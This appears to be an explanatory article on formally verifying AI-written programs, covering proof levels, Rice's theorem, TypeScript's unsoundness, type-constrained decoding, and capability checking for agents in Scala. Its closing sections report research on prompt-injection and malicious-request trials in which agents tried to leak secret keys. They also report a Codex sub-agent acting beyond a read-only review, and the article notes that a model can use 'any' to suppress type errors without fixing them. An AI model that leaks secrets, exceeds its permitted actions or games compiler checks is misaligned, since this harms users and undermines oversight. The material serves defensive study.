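# Formal verification of AI-generated programs: what static checkers can establish and what they cannot

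## What a static checker proves about a program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do when it runs. The proof compares the program with a *specification*, a precise statement in a logical language of what the program must do. *Static checkers* do much of this work. These tools draw conclusions about a program's behaviour from its text, or from the binary file that the computer executes, without running it. Examples include the type checker inside an ordinary compiler and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, in which a small program checks every step of a proof written by a person or another program.

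Language models that write code give these tools a new use. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits describes a conference of AI developers where many expected that programmers would soon stop looking at code altogether. The engineer gave three leading models a C function that returns n + 1 and asked for a Python translation. All three wrote `return n + 1` without noting that this changes the function's meaning. Python's integers grow as large as they need to, but in C the result of adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so the program may wrap round to a negative number, crash, or do something else. The engineer recommends tools that can prove that a model's code keeps the intended behaviour. How much assurance such a proof gives depends on what it proves, which varies a good deal even for a very small function.

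### Some runs and all runs

The function below takes a non-empty array of integers and returns the index of its largest element. Indices start at 0, so the last of n elements has index n − 1.

```
function largest(a: int[]): int
    n = length(a)
    r = 0
    i = 1
    while i < n:
        if a[i] > a[r]: r = i
        i = i + 1
    return r
```

A tester would run the program on a few arrays, such as [3, 5, 2], and check that the answer is 1. With 32-bit integers there are 2³²⁰ different arrays of length ten alone, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so the tester can try only a negligible fraction of them. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave an example from hardware. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible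 fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew beforehand which ones would come up. The problem is worse for large programs. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, Dijkstra estimated that the whole is correct with probability of roughly p to the power N. With 500 parts and p = 0.99, that is under 1 per cent.

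In an August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*, Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. Such a proof treats the input as algebra treats an unknown. For example, we can prove that a[i] ≤ a[r] after the line `if a[i] > a[r]: r = i` runs. If the test succeeds, r is set to i, so both sides are the same element. If the test fails, a[i] was already no greater than a[r]. These two cases prove this for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit integers. A proof for the whole loop needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here the invariant is that a[r] is the largest of the first i elements.

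Testing can prove a claim about a finite set of inputs if it covers every member, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. This qualifies Dijkstra's statement that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. For example, there are 84 arrays of length one to three whose elements are integers from 0 to 3. Testing `largest` on all of them takes almost no time and proves it correct for those arrays.

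### One function at four levels

The heading of `largest` already contains a weak specification, its type, which requires the function to take an array of integers and return an integer. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a function `inc` that should add 1 to an integer but subtracts 1 instead. A type checker accepts it because its type, integer to integer, is correct. A version of `largest` that overwrites every element of the array with 0 and then returns 0 also has the right type, even though it destroys the caller's data.

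A check on effects would catch this. An *effect* is anything a piece of code does besides returning a value, such as writing a file or using the network, and the only one that `largest` needs is to read the array. Stating this in a claim about results is awkward, because the claim would have to list everything in memory that stays the same. The documentation of OpenJML, a checker for Java, recommends a separate clause called a *frame condition*, which lists the memory locations that a function may change and requires every other location to keep its value. If the list is empty, the version that overwrites the array fails the check. The check would not catch a version of the original that lacks the line `i = i + 1`, because that version still only reads the array. It gives the right answer on an array of one element but runs forever on anything longer.

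To rule that out, a checker must prove termination. The original loop stops because n − i starts at n − 1, falls by one on each pass, and cannot go below 0 while the loop is running. Such a quantity is called a *ranking function*. The same termination argument holds if the programmer types `<` instead of `>` in the comparison, but the function then returns the index of the smallest element.

The caller wanted an index r such that 0 ≤ r < n and a[i] ≤ a[r] for every i from 0 to n − 1. This is a *postcondition*, which must hold when the function returns. A *precondition* must hold when the function is called, and here it is n > 0. Without it, no program could meet the specification, because an empty array has no valid index to return. The effect check is still necessary, because the version that wipes the array also meets the postcondition. Once every element is 0, index 0 does point to a largest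 element.

Even a program that satisfies the full postcondition can be wrong. Suppose the array holds bids in order of arrival, and the auction's rules give a tie to the earlier bid. A version with `>=` in the comparison satisfies every line of the specification, but it picks the wrong winner in a tie because it returns the last of the equal bids.

*Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1973) sets out two kinds of correctness. A program is *partially correct* if its result meets the specification whenever it finishes, and *totally correct* if it also always finishes. The version without `i = i + 1` is partially correct because it never returns a wrong index. A function that consists only of an endless loop is partially correct for every postcondition.

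At a verification contest in Turin in October 2011, six teams had an hour to verify a ten-line Java function that finds the largest element of an array. The function starts one index at each end and discards the smaller element until the two indices meet. *The COST IC0701 Verification Competition 2011* (Bormer, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2012) reports that four teams proved the postcondition. A fifth had added array support to its tool only the day before and had no complete solution. The sixth used AProVE, a termination prover, which proved in under five seconds that the loop terminates. AProVE translated the loop into two rules that record the array's length and the two indices but not the array's contents, so a version that finds the smallest element would have produced the same rules and the same proof.

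The stronger proofs took more work. Two of the successful teams needed about fifteen minutes each, and most of the difficulty lay in the loop invariant. Filliâtre's *Find the maximal element in an array*, a published solution from one of the tools, uses the precondition and postcondition given above with a different algorithm, which is possible because the specification constrains only the result. Writing the specification also carried risk. In the next task, finding the largest value in a tree, the team using the language Dafny forgot to require that the returned value occur in the tree, so a function that returned some enormous number would have passed.

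In Dafny, a programmer can write all four levels into the heading of one function. Besides types, the language's reference manual describes clauses for preconditions and postconditions, for what a function may read and write, and for the quantity that proves termination. Few programs come with all of these. Livshits, of Imperial College London, argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that the full specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program.

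### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

A checker is *sound* for a property if it never accepts a program that lacks the property, and *complete* if it accepts every program that has it. Bertrand Meyer, a professor emeritus of software engineering at ETH Zurich, points out in Communications of the ACM that either is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. He also warns that both terms depend on what the checker is for. Suppose a tool mistakenly reports that a piece of code can never run. The tool is incomplete if it advises programmers on style, because it has raised a false alarm, but unsound if it is part of a compiler that then deletes the code.

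For almost any property worth checking, nobody can build a checker that is sound, complete and certain to answer. This limit stems from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program p ever stops when it runs on a given input k. Turing proved that no algorithm answers this correctly for every p and k. Suppose one did, and call it H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D runs on its own text, it stops exactly when H answers that it does not, so H is wrong about D.

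Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in a 1953 paper. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. Such a property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. For any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem holds for any programming language that can express every algorithm, which includes all the usual ones.

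The array function shows why. Suppose a checker M could correctly report, for any program, whether it returns the index of the largest element for every non-empty array. For any program p and input k, we could then write a program t that takes an array, runs p on k, discards the result, and then runs `largest` on the array and returns the index. If p stops on k, t behaves exactly like `largest`; otherwise t never returns anything. M would therefore accept t exactly when p stops on k, so M could be used to solve the halting problem without running p or t. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, M cannot exist.

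No checker can decide partial correctness for every program either. A t that never returns is partially correct, so this time the second step of t is a faulty function, say one that always returns −1. Now t is partially correct exactly when p does not stop, and the same contradiction follows. In the slides to *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach use one line of code to make the argument for whether a variable ever changes. The code sets x to 17, runs a given machine, and sets x to 18 if the machine halts, so x is constant exactly when the machine never halts.

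An automatic checker for a non-trivial property of behaviour must, on some programs, accept wrongly, reject wrongly, return "unknown" or run for ever. Its designers can choose which, and designers of type systems usually choose to reject wrongly. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that applies its argument to itself, which common type checkers reject although it does nothing wrong. Designers of termination provers prefer "unknown", and they set a time limit so that a search that might run for ever also returns "unknown". The scoring at the International Competition on Software Verification encourages this. According to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026), a tool there loses no points for "unknown", but loses 32 for a wrong "terminates" and gains 2 for a correct one.

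Many engineers deliberately build checkers that can accept faulty programs. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* describes this unsoundness as ubiquitous among practical tools that analyse whole programs. Their builders leave out language features that are very hard to analyse, such as reflection, by which a program inspects or alters itself as it runs. Users' impatience with false alarms is another reason to accept unsoundness. Meyer calls it a golden rule that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because programmers stop reading its reports. An unsound tool can be good at finding bugs, but when it reports none, that does not prove the program is free of them.

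The theorem rules out a single tool that is right about all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is beyond proof. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), which includes a version of its argument for the proof assistant Rocq, illustrates the difference with a C program. The user enters a polynomial with integer coefficients, and the program tries combinations of natural numbers in turn until the polynomial equals 0. It stops at x = 2 for x² − 4 but never stops for x² − 2, as a line of arithmetic proves. An analyser that could tell for every polynomial whether the program stops would also decide which of these equations have solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do that.

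One can also change the task, either by restricting the language or by having someone supply the hard part of the proof. Rocq restricts the language by accepting a recursive function only if a simple rule applied to its text shows that the recursion must end. Bernardi and colleagues note that the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough for writing device drivers. Supplying the hard part helps because the search for a proof may never end, while checking each step of a finished proof is routine and always ends. If a person or a language model writes the loop invariant for `largest`, the checker doesn't have to search for it, and a sound checker will reject a bad suggestion. Turing evidently saw no conflict between the limit on what computers can decide and the practice of proving programs correct. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) begins the history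 of program proofs with his 1949 paper "Checking a large routine", which came thirteen years after his paper that founded the theory of what computers cannot decide.

### Verdicts and assumptions

The strongest conclusion a checker can reach is a proof for all runs, which covers every array, of any length, that satisfies the precondition. A weaker one is a proof up to a bound, for instance for arrays of at most 100 elements, or for runs that pass through each loop at most 100 times. Such a proof is as good as any other within the bound but guarantees nothing beyond it. For example, a version of `largest` that looks only at the first 100 elements passes the 100-element check but can fail on longer arrays.

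The third is a counterexample, an input on which the program breaks its specification. For example, the version with the reversed comparison returns 0 on the array [3, 5]. A counterexample requires the least trust, because anyone can check it by running the program. The exception is non-termination, which no finite run can demonstrate. For that, the software verification competition requires a description of a path that leads back into itself, which a second tool checks. A warning alone is weaker than a counterexample, because a checker that uses approximations may warn about a run that cannot happen. Until someone confirms the run, the warning is no more informative than "unknown".

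Even a proof that covers all runs is a proof about a model of the program. It holds for the running program only if the *trusted base* is correct, meaning everything the proof depends on but does not itself check. The trusted base includes the checker and its account of the language, such as whether integers can overflow, as they can in C but not in Python. Bormer and colleagues report that at the Turin contest, the KeY team switched on its tool's check for integer overflow only for the array task, to show that it could, and skipped it for the others. Skipping the check would do no harm in `largest`, because i never exceeds n, but it can hide a real bug in a binary search that adds two large indices to find their midpoint.

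The size of the trusted base depends on how many layers of the system the proof covers. A 2009 proof showed that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. *seL4*, the report on that proof, lists the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine as taken on trust. A later proof covered the compiled binary, so users no longer need to trust the compiler and linker, according to the seL4 project. They must still trust the hardware and, according to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*, about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

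In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the verification company Cryspen describes telling customers what the company verifies, which specifications it verifies against, what it assumes without proof, and what the limits are. Readers can ask four similar questions about any checking result.

Interpreting a checker's result requires knowing which property it proved, which programs the result covers, what it assumes, and what can still go wrong. For `largest`, the property might be the type alone, or total correctness for the postcondition above together with a guarantee that the function only reads the array. The result may cover this one function, every program the checker accepts, or the part of a collection that the tool could handle before its time ran out. Programs it rejected or gave up on may be correct, but the checker has proved nothing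 about them. The result for `largest` assumes that the array is not empty, that no other part of the program changes it while the loop is running, and that the compiler and processor work correctly. Even with the proof, a caller can pass an empty array and get back an index that does not exist, or two bidders can offer the same price.

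## Type checking of TypeScript written by language models

The type is the weakest of the properties that a checker can prove about `largest`, but the proof takes programmers very little work because the ordinary compiler produces it. TypeScript, which Microsoft created by adding types to JavaScript, is a useful case for judging the value of such a proof. Its compiler checks the types, then removes them and outputs plain JavaScript, so nothing checks them again while the program runs.

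### From typing rules to type soundness

A type checker maintains a *type environment*, a table that gives the type of every name declared so far. It works outwards from the smallest expressions. The number 42 has type `number`, and adding two numbers gives another `number`. A function call is valid if each argument has the type that the function's heading requires, and the call then has the function's return type. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example that the model CodeLlama 34B wrote:

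```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num, 10) ...
```

The function `Number` returns a `number`, so `num` has that type. But `parseInt` requires a `string` as its first argument, so the checker rejects the program whatever `text` contains. The rejection does not prove that the program would fail, because JavaScript would convert `num` to a string without raising an error.

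A *type soundness* theorem connects the typing rules with what happens at run time. The blog post *TypeScript is not as Sound as You Think* gives a standard definition, in which an expression of type T is either already a value or can take one more step of computation, and the result of that step still has type T. Applying this repeatedly shows that a well-typed program never reaches an operation that makes no sense, such as calling a number as if it were a function, and that an expression of type `number` produces a number if it finishes.

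Language designers prove such a theorem once, by going through the typing rules one at a time, and it then covers every program the checker accepts. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number is correct or that the program stops, since an endless loop can always take another step. It holds only for the version of the language in the proof. Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) mentions that in 2016 two researchers discovered that Java had become unsound.

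### Blocking tokens that lead to type errors

A language model writes a program one *token*, or short piece of text, at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one. In tests of six models, Mündler and colleagues found that on average 6 per cent of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and 94 per cent were failed type checks. Earlier methods that blocked only tokens with invalid syntax could therefore prevent few of these errors.

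The method, *type-constrained decoding*, checks each token before adding it to the program. If no continuation could turn the result into a well-typed program, the system sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. An ordinary type checker can't determine whether such a continuation exists, because it checks complete programs and would reject almost any half-written one.

An expression with the wrong type may still become correct as more code is added. In `parseInt(num`, `num` is a `number`, but `parseInt` requires a `string`. A comma or closing bracket would end the argument while its type is still wrong, so the system must block both. It can allow a full stop because the code could continue as `num.toString()`. To check whether the required type can be reached, the system searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, reading the member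 `toString` leads to a function that returns a `string`, and calling that function leads to `string`. With the comma blocked, CodeLlama 34B generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

The graph is infinite because every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself, and that function has its own `valueOf`, and so on. To make sure the search stops, Mündler and colleagues skip most types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal. The search remains sound, because each path it finds corresponds to code that someone could write, but it is incomplete and may block a token that a correct program needs. They proved soundness for a small core language. For the larger part of TypeScript that their tool supports, they relied on about 400 tests and frequent comparison with the official compiler.

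They evaluated the method on TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval (159 problems) and MBPP (384 problems). The six models had between 2 and 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, type constraints cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 75 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have cut that number by only 9 per cent on HumanEval and by less on MBPP.

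Functional correctness, the share of programs that passed all the tests supplied with a problem, improved much less. It rose by 3.5 per cent in relative terms for programs written from scratch and by 5 per cent for translations from Python. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, compilation failures fell from 17 to 2 in 636 attempts, while the pass rate rose from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent. The largest gain, 37 per cent, was in repairing programs that did not compile, which the models did badly without help.

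Because the tool does not support all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used constraints only to regenerate those that did not. Programs that did not compile already counted as failures, so replacing them could raise the pass rate but not lower it. The result supports using type constraints as a fallback after an ordinary compiler has rejected a program, but it does not show what happens when the constraints apply from the start.

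### Constraints from the first token

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same tool to every program. They ran the same six models ten times at each of three *temperatures*, which control how random the choice of token is. This produced about 57,000 programs for HumanEval and, with two of the models, 47,000 for MBPP. Unconstrained generation passed significantly more tests than constrained generation in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, and the other two showed no significant difference. The percentages below are for HumanEval at the lowest temperature.

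| Model | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8 | 90.7 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.6 | 92.7 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3 | 94.6 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6 | 94.9 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3 | 95.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1 | 90.9 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

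For four of the six models, the constraints reduced the share of programs that compiled. Most of the constrained programs that failed to compile were unfinished because generation had reached its limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

Biagiola and colleagues trace the losses to valid TypeScript that the tool rejects. They list four unsupported features: imports, user-defined types, type inference, and forward references, which are uses of a function before its definition. In one HumanEval problem, which asks for a count of even and odd palindromes, Gemma 2 2B would use a function named `isPalindrome` and define it further down the file. TypeScript allows this, but the tool accepts only names that are already defined. Once the model had written `is`, the tool forced it to continue with an existing name, and it produced `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number.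 The finished program was well-typed but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time. The tool would have rejected 982 (23 per cent) of the 4,231 compiling programs that this model wrote without constraints.

Training a model to write programs that the tool accepts recovered some of the loss. With constraints, Qwen2.5 32B's score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, still below its 82.0 per cent without them. To test a complete set of rules, Biagiola and colleagues enforced the whole grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Gemma 2 2B produced exactly the right file in 48.1 per cent of attempts with constraints and 31.3 per cent without. The much stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 62.5 per cent either way, because it made almost no syntax errors. When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid a space before the equals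 sign, the model's score fell to 1.9 per cent.

The two studies are compatible. Constraints help a model that makes many errors, provided the rules accept nearly all the correct code it would write. Otherwise it is safer to let the model finish and then run the real compiler. Outsiders can usually only do the latter with closed commercial models, because constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible tokens and, as Mündler and colleagues note, the providers' interfaces return only the chosen tokens.

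### Well-typed programs that fail their tests

The unconstrained results also show that a successful type check is weak evidence of correctness. On HumanEval, 98.1 per cent of Qwen2.5 32B's programs compiled and 82.3 per cent passed the tests, so about 16 per cent of the programs that compiled were wrong. The compiler rejected only about one in nine of the faulty programs. For Gemma 2 2B, 61 per cent of the programs that compiled were wrong. The true error rates may be higher, since a faulty program can pass a finite set of tests.

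These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's best. More recent measurements come from other languages. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) examined 6,020 attempts by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write programs for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory equipment. In 8.65 per cent of attempts the program failed to compile, and in 12.39 per cent it ran to completion but behaved wrongly, which is about one in seven of the programs that ran to completion. The compiler caught a larger share of the failures than it did for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, possibly because controller languages are much rarer than TypeScript in the models' training text. Mündler and colleagues cite a similar pattern in older models, which made more compilation errors in OCaml and Haskell than in better-known languages.

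*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found that wrong answers were the most common failure in C++ programming contests, with compilation errors second for several models. When a model was given a generated explanation of the solution, more of its programs compiled and ran, but many of those failed the hidden tests.

The errors that compilers catch are often minor. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classified compilation errors in generated C, C++, Java and Rust, and most were missing imports or arguments of the wrong type. Missing imports accounted for 56.6 per cent of the errors in C++. A missing import is easy to repair and is not evidence of whether the algorithm is right.

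### Where TypeScript is unsound by design

Most of these faulty programs have the right types and compute the wrong thing, which no type soundness theorem rules out. TypeScript also accepts programs whose values do not have the types it assigns to them. In this example, the array of bids is empty:

```
const bids: number[] = [];
const first = bids[0];            // the checker assigns type number
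console.log(first.toFixed(2));    // fails at run time
```

JavaScript returns the special value `undefined` for an element that does not exist, and the program crashes on the last line when it tries to read `toFixed` from that value. The fault can be harder to notice in arithmetic, because `first + 1` gives `NaN`, JavaScript's marker for an invalid number, instead of crashing, and `NaN` can spread through later calculations. A TypeScript version of `largest` would cause this problem in its caller, because it returns index 0 for an empty array and the checker would accept code that then reads `bids[0]` as a number.

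TypeScript's published design goals list a sound type system as a non-goal. They also require that types add no run-time overhead and that existing JavaScript keep its behaviour. *Soundness*, a page in the official TypeScript documentation, describes a trade-off in favour of simplicity and usability. A sound language typically checks array indexes at run time and stops with a defined error if one is invalid, but TypeScript adds no such check.

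TypeScript is also *gradually typed*, which means that programmers can add types to one part of a program and leave another unchecked. The type `any` marks the unchecked parts. The checker allows every operation on a value of type `any` and lets the program use it wherever another type is required. The documentation gives this example of a *cast*, an instruction to treat a value as having a particular type:

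```
const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;
```

The TypeScript compiler removes this cast from its output, whereas many languages would check it at run time. `usersAge` therefore still holds text, and adding 1 to it gives the text "231", although the checker treats the result as a number. The same thing can happen without an explicit cast, because `JSON.parse`, the standard function for reading data from other systems, returns `any`. A model that must get its code past the compiler can also easily use `any` to remove an error message without fixing the cause.

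Stricter settings close some of the gaps. A group of checks called `strict` has been on by default since TypeScript 6.0 in March 2026, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *TypeScript 6.0 Ships as Final JavaScript-Based Release, Clears Path for Go-Native 7.0* (2026). One of them, `strictNullChecks`, gives `undefined` its own type. For example, searching a list of users for a name may find nobody, so the result has type "user or `undefined`", and the checker rejects code that reads the user's age without first testing for `undefined`. Another reports function parameters whose type the checker would otherwise silently treat as `any`. A third, on function types, rejects programs that pass a handler expecting keyboard events to code that will send it mouse events.

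None of this affects the empty array, which the checker catches only with TypeScript's *noUncheckedIndexedAccess* setting. The setting adds `undefined` to the type of any element that the program has not explicitly declared, so `bids[0]` has type "number or `undefined`" and the checker rejects the example above. The list of changed defaults in Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (July 2026) does not include this setting, so programmers have to turn it on themselves. With it on, the checker would also reject the comparison `a[i] > a[r]` in `largest`, even though both indices are always valid when the array is not empty. This is because the checker doesn't connect the loop condition with the length of the array. The programmer can add a needless test or write `a[i]!`, which makes the checker assume that the element exists and brings back the original fault if it doesn't.

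Even with all these settings on, TypeScript still allows explicit uses of `any` and casts. A separate tool, typescript-eslint, can report some of them. Its *no-unsafe-member-access* rule, for instance, flags code that reads a member of a value of type `any`. According to its documentation, the rule may be hard to turn on in a project that already has many uses of `any`.

It is unclear whether avoiding `any` prevents many bugs. *To Type or Not to Type?* (2022) compared JavaScript and TypeScript applications on GitHub from before coding agents were common. Applications that used `any` less were easier to understand but did not have significantly fewer bugs. The study could have missed a real effect, because it compared existing projects that differed in much besides their types and relied on how developers had recorded their bug fixes.

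### Refinement types

The trouble with `a[i]` is that `number` is too coarse a type for an array index. Effective TypeScript gives a similar case: the function `Math.random` returns a value that is at least 0 and less than 1, but TypeScript has no way to express that range. A *refinement type* attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type. An essay from Imperial College London gives the example of `PositiveInt`, an integer that must be greater than zero. For `largest`, the return type could be

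{ r : int | 0 ≤ r < length(a) },

which describes the integers that are valid indices of a.

To check the function against this type, the checker turns each assignment to r into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such formulas can be satisfied. When the loop sets r to i, the loop condition ensures that i < length(a), and i is at least 1 because it starts there and only grows, so the new r is a valid index. The first assignment, r = 0, requires 0 < length(a), which is false for an empty array, so the checker rejects the function until the type of a also requires at least one element. The checker then accepts every array access in `largest` without the needless tests, and rejects any call that might pass an empty array.

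Someone has to write these conditions, or a tool has to infer them. The condition on r is a loop invariant, the part the teams at the Turin contest found hardest. Designers usually restrict the conditions to simple arithmetic and similar logic to keep the solver's answers reliable, so the checker rejects some correct programs whose proofs need more. Arrays that can change length are also a problem in a language like TypeScript. If another part of the program removes an element, a proof that i < length(a) may no longer apply, so the checker has to track everything that could alter the array. TypeScript has no refinement types of this kind, so a programmer who wants them must use a research extension or another language, such as Haskell with the Liquid Haskell checker.

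The Imperial College essay also describes *dependent types*, which can contain values from the program. The type of a function that multiplies two matrices can require that the number of columns in one equal the number of rows in the other, and model-written code that breaks this rule will not compile. According to the essay, such strict rules make generation much harder for the model, and nobody yet knows how well constrained decoding will work with them at scale. The rules also cover only the verified code. Data from a file or a database arrives without a proof, so the program must test it at run time before giving it a refined type.

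A refinement type guarantees only what its condition states. The version of `largest` with the comparison reversed passes the check above because it always returns a valid index. Putting the full postcondition into the return type would exclude this version, but proving that a correct version satisfies that type takes the same kind of work as a proof in Dafny. The types would also have to record effects to catch the version that overwrites the array.

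## Effect checking of agent-written code in Scala

The version of `largest` that overwrites its array passes a type check because an ordinary function type describes only inputs and outputs. A function from text to text may convert its input to capitals and also send the text to a server. It returns the same result whether or not it sends the text, so inspecting the result doesn't help either. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's report that a sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated an unrelated image during what was supposed to be a read-only review and saved it outside the repository. The repository itself stayed unchanged.

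An *effect system* extends type checking to effects such as network use. Each function's type lists the effects that a call may have. The checker builds this list from the function's body, so if the body calls something that uses the network, the list includes the network. The checker examines every branch, so the list holds for all runs. This is especially useful for an *agent*, a program in which a language model acts on files, accounts and websites, because the model's code often runs immediately without anyone reading it.

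*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026) presents TACIT, a system that applies such a check to agent-written code in Scala 3, which Odersky designed. The agent writes a short Scala program that uses its tools, instead of calling them one at a time, and the compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

### Capture sets and pure functions

TACIT controls effects through capabilities. A capability is an ordinary program value, such as an object that represents a folder, and code can read or write the folder only by using that value. *Capture checking*, an extension of Scala's type checker, records in a value's type which capabilities the value holds. For example, `String ->{io} String` is the type of a function from text to text that holds `io`, a capability for input and output. The braces contain the *capture set*. A *pure* function, such as one of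 type `String -> String`, has an empty capture set, so it cannot write a file, send data or print.

Suppose an agent has to work on a confidential contract. TACIT's library returns the contract as a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper from which the agent has no way to extract the text. The agent can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result again. Here `send` is a library function that needs `io`:

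```
val contract: Classified[String] = readClassified("contract.txt")

contract.map(text => text.toUpperCase)           // String -> String: accepted
contract.map(text => { send(io, text); text })   // String ->{io} String: rejected
```

The signature of `map` requires a pure function. The compiler collects the capabilities that the second function's body uses, finds `io`, and gives the function the type `String ->{io} String`. A function may use fewer capabilities than its context allows, but not more, so the compiler rejects the program. In Odersky and colleagues' experiments, this check stopped agents that tried to print a GitHub key inside `map` or write classified text to an ordinary file handle.

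Odersky and colleagues call this *local purity*, because the rest of the program can still use files and the network. It supports *non-interference*, an information-flow guarantee that changing the secret does not change anything the agent can observe. If the agent prints the wrapper, it sees `Classified(****)` whatever the contract contains, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. To summarise the contract, the agent can call `chat`, which passes the text to a second, trusted model on the user's machine and wraps the answer.

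A *sandbox*, which restricts the files and network addresses that a whole process can use, can't provide this guarantee. The agent may have good reason to read a private file and to contact a cloud model, so the sandbox permits both. It then can't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to the model.

The check also rejects some harmless programs, as expected from Rice's theorem. For example, a function that uses `io` only in a branch that never runs still has `io` in its capture set.

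Capture checking also limits how long an agent can keep a capability. When an agent needs access to a folder, it receives a capability that is valid only within one block of code. In one run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block. Each handle's type included the folder capability, which does not exist outside the block, so the compiler rejected the program.

### Leaks and task scores

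To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks, such as summarising a classified incident report, with each of ten *prompt injections*, instructions planted in text that the agent reads. In 11 further trials, the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone with authority, such as a system administrator. They ran two models through all 131 trials, both with and without the `Classified` wrapper. The table counts the trials in which secret content appeared in the agent's output.

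| Model and kind of trial | Trials | Leaks with wrapper | Leaks without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt injection | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious request | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, prompt injection | 120 | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious request | 11 | 0 | 8 |

The injection trials are weak evidence for the type system, because only 3 of the 240 leaked anything without it. The malicious requests are a better test, because 10 of 22 succeeded without the wrapper and none with it. The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the legitimate trials with it and 83.3 per cent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it. Odersky and colleagues think Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be an artefact of their set-up, because it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes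 stopped to warn the user about an injection.

In AgentDojo, a public set of injection attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel, one attack in 1,926 succeeded against TACIT. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews, as the policy allowed, in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel. CaMeL, a system that tracks sensitive data while the program runs, also let through one attack in 1,926. Task completion varied widely. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9 per cent of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4 per cent, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3 per cent of the travel tasks and CaMeL only 1.4 per cent.

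The purity check may explain only part of the AgentDojo result. The model's instructions mention side effects inside functions passed to `map`, and the published signature of `sendMoney` includes no capability. Much of the protection probably came from wrapping emails and web pages so that the planning model never read the injected text.

Agents performed about as well on ordinary tasks when they wrote Scala as when they used standard tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala, averaged over ten runs per task. The compiler rejected between 0.3 and 7.9 per cent of the programs, which usually needed only one or two more attempts. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to structured results and helpful compiler errors. The airline and shop functions name no capabilities in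 their headings, so the scores are weak evidence of how capability rules affect performance. SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, is a better test because the agent had to request access to files and commands. MiniMax M2.5, the only model tested on it, fixed 41.7 per cent of the bugs with Scala and 43.3 per cent with standard tools.

### LACUNA and permissions from scope

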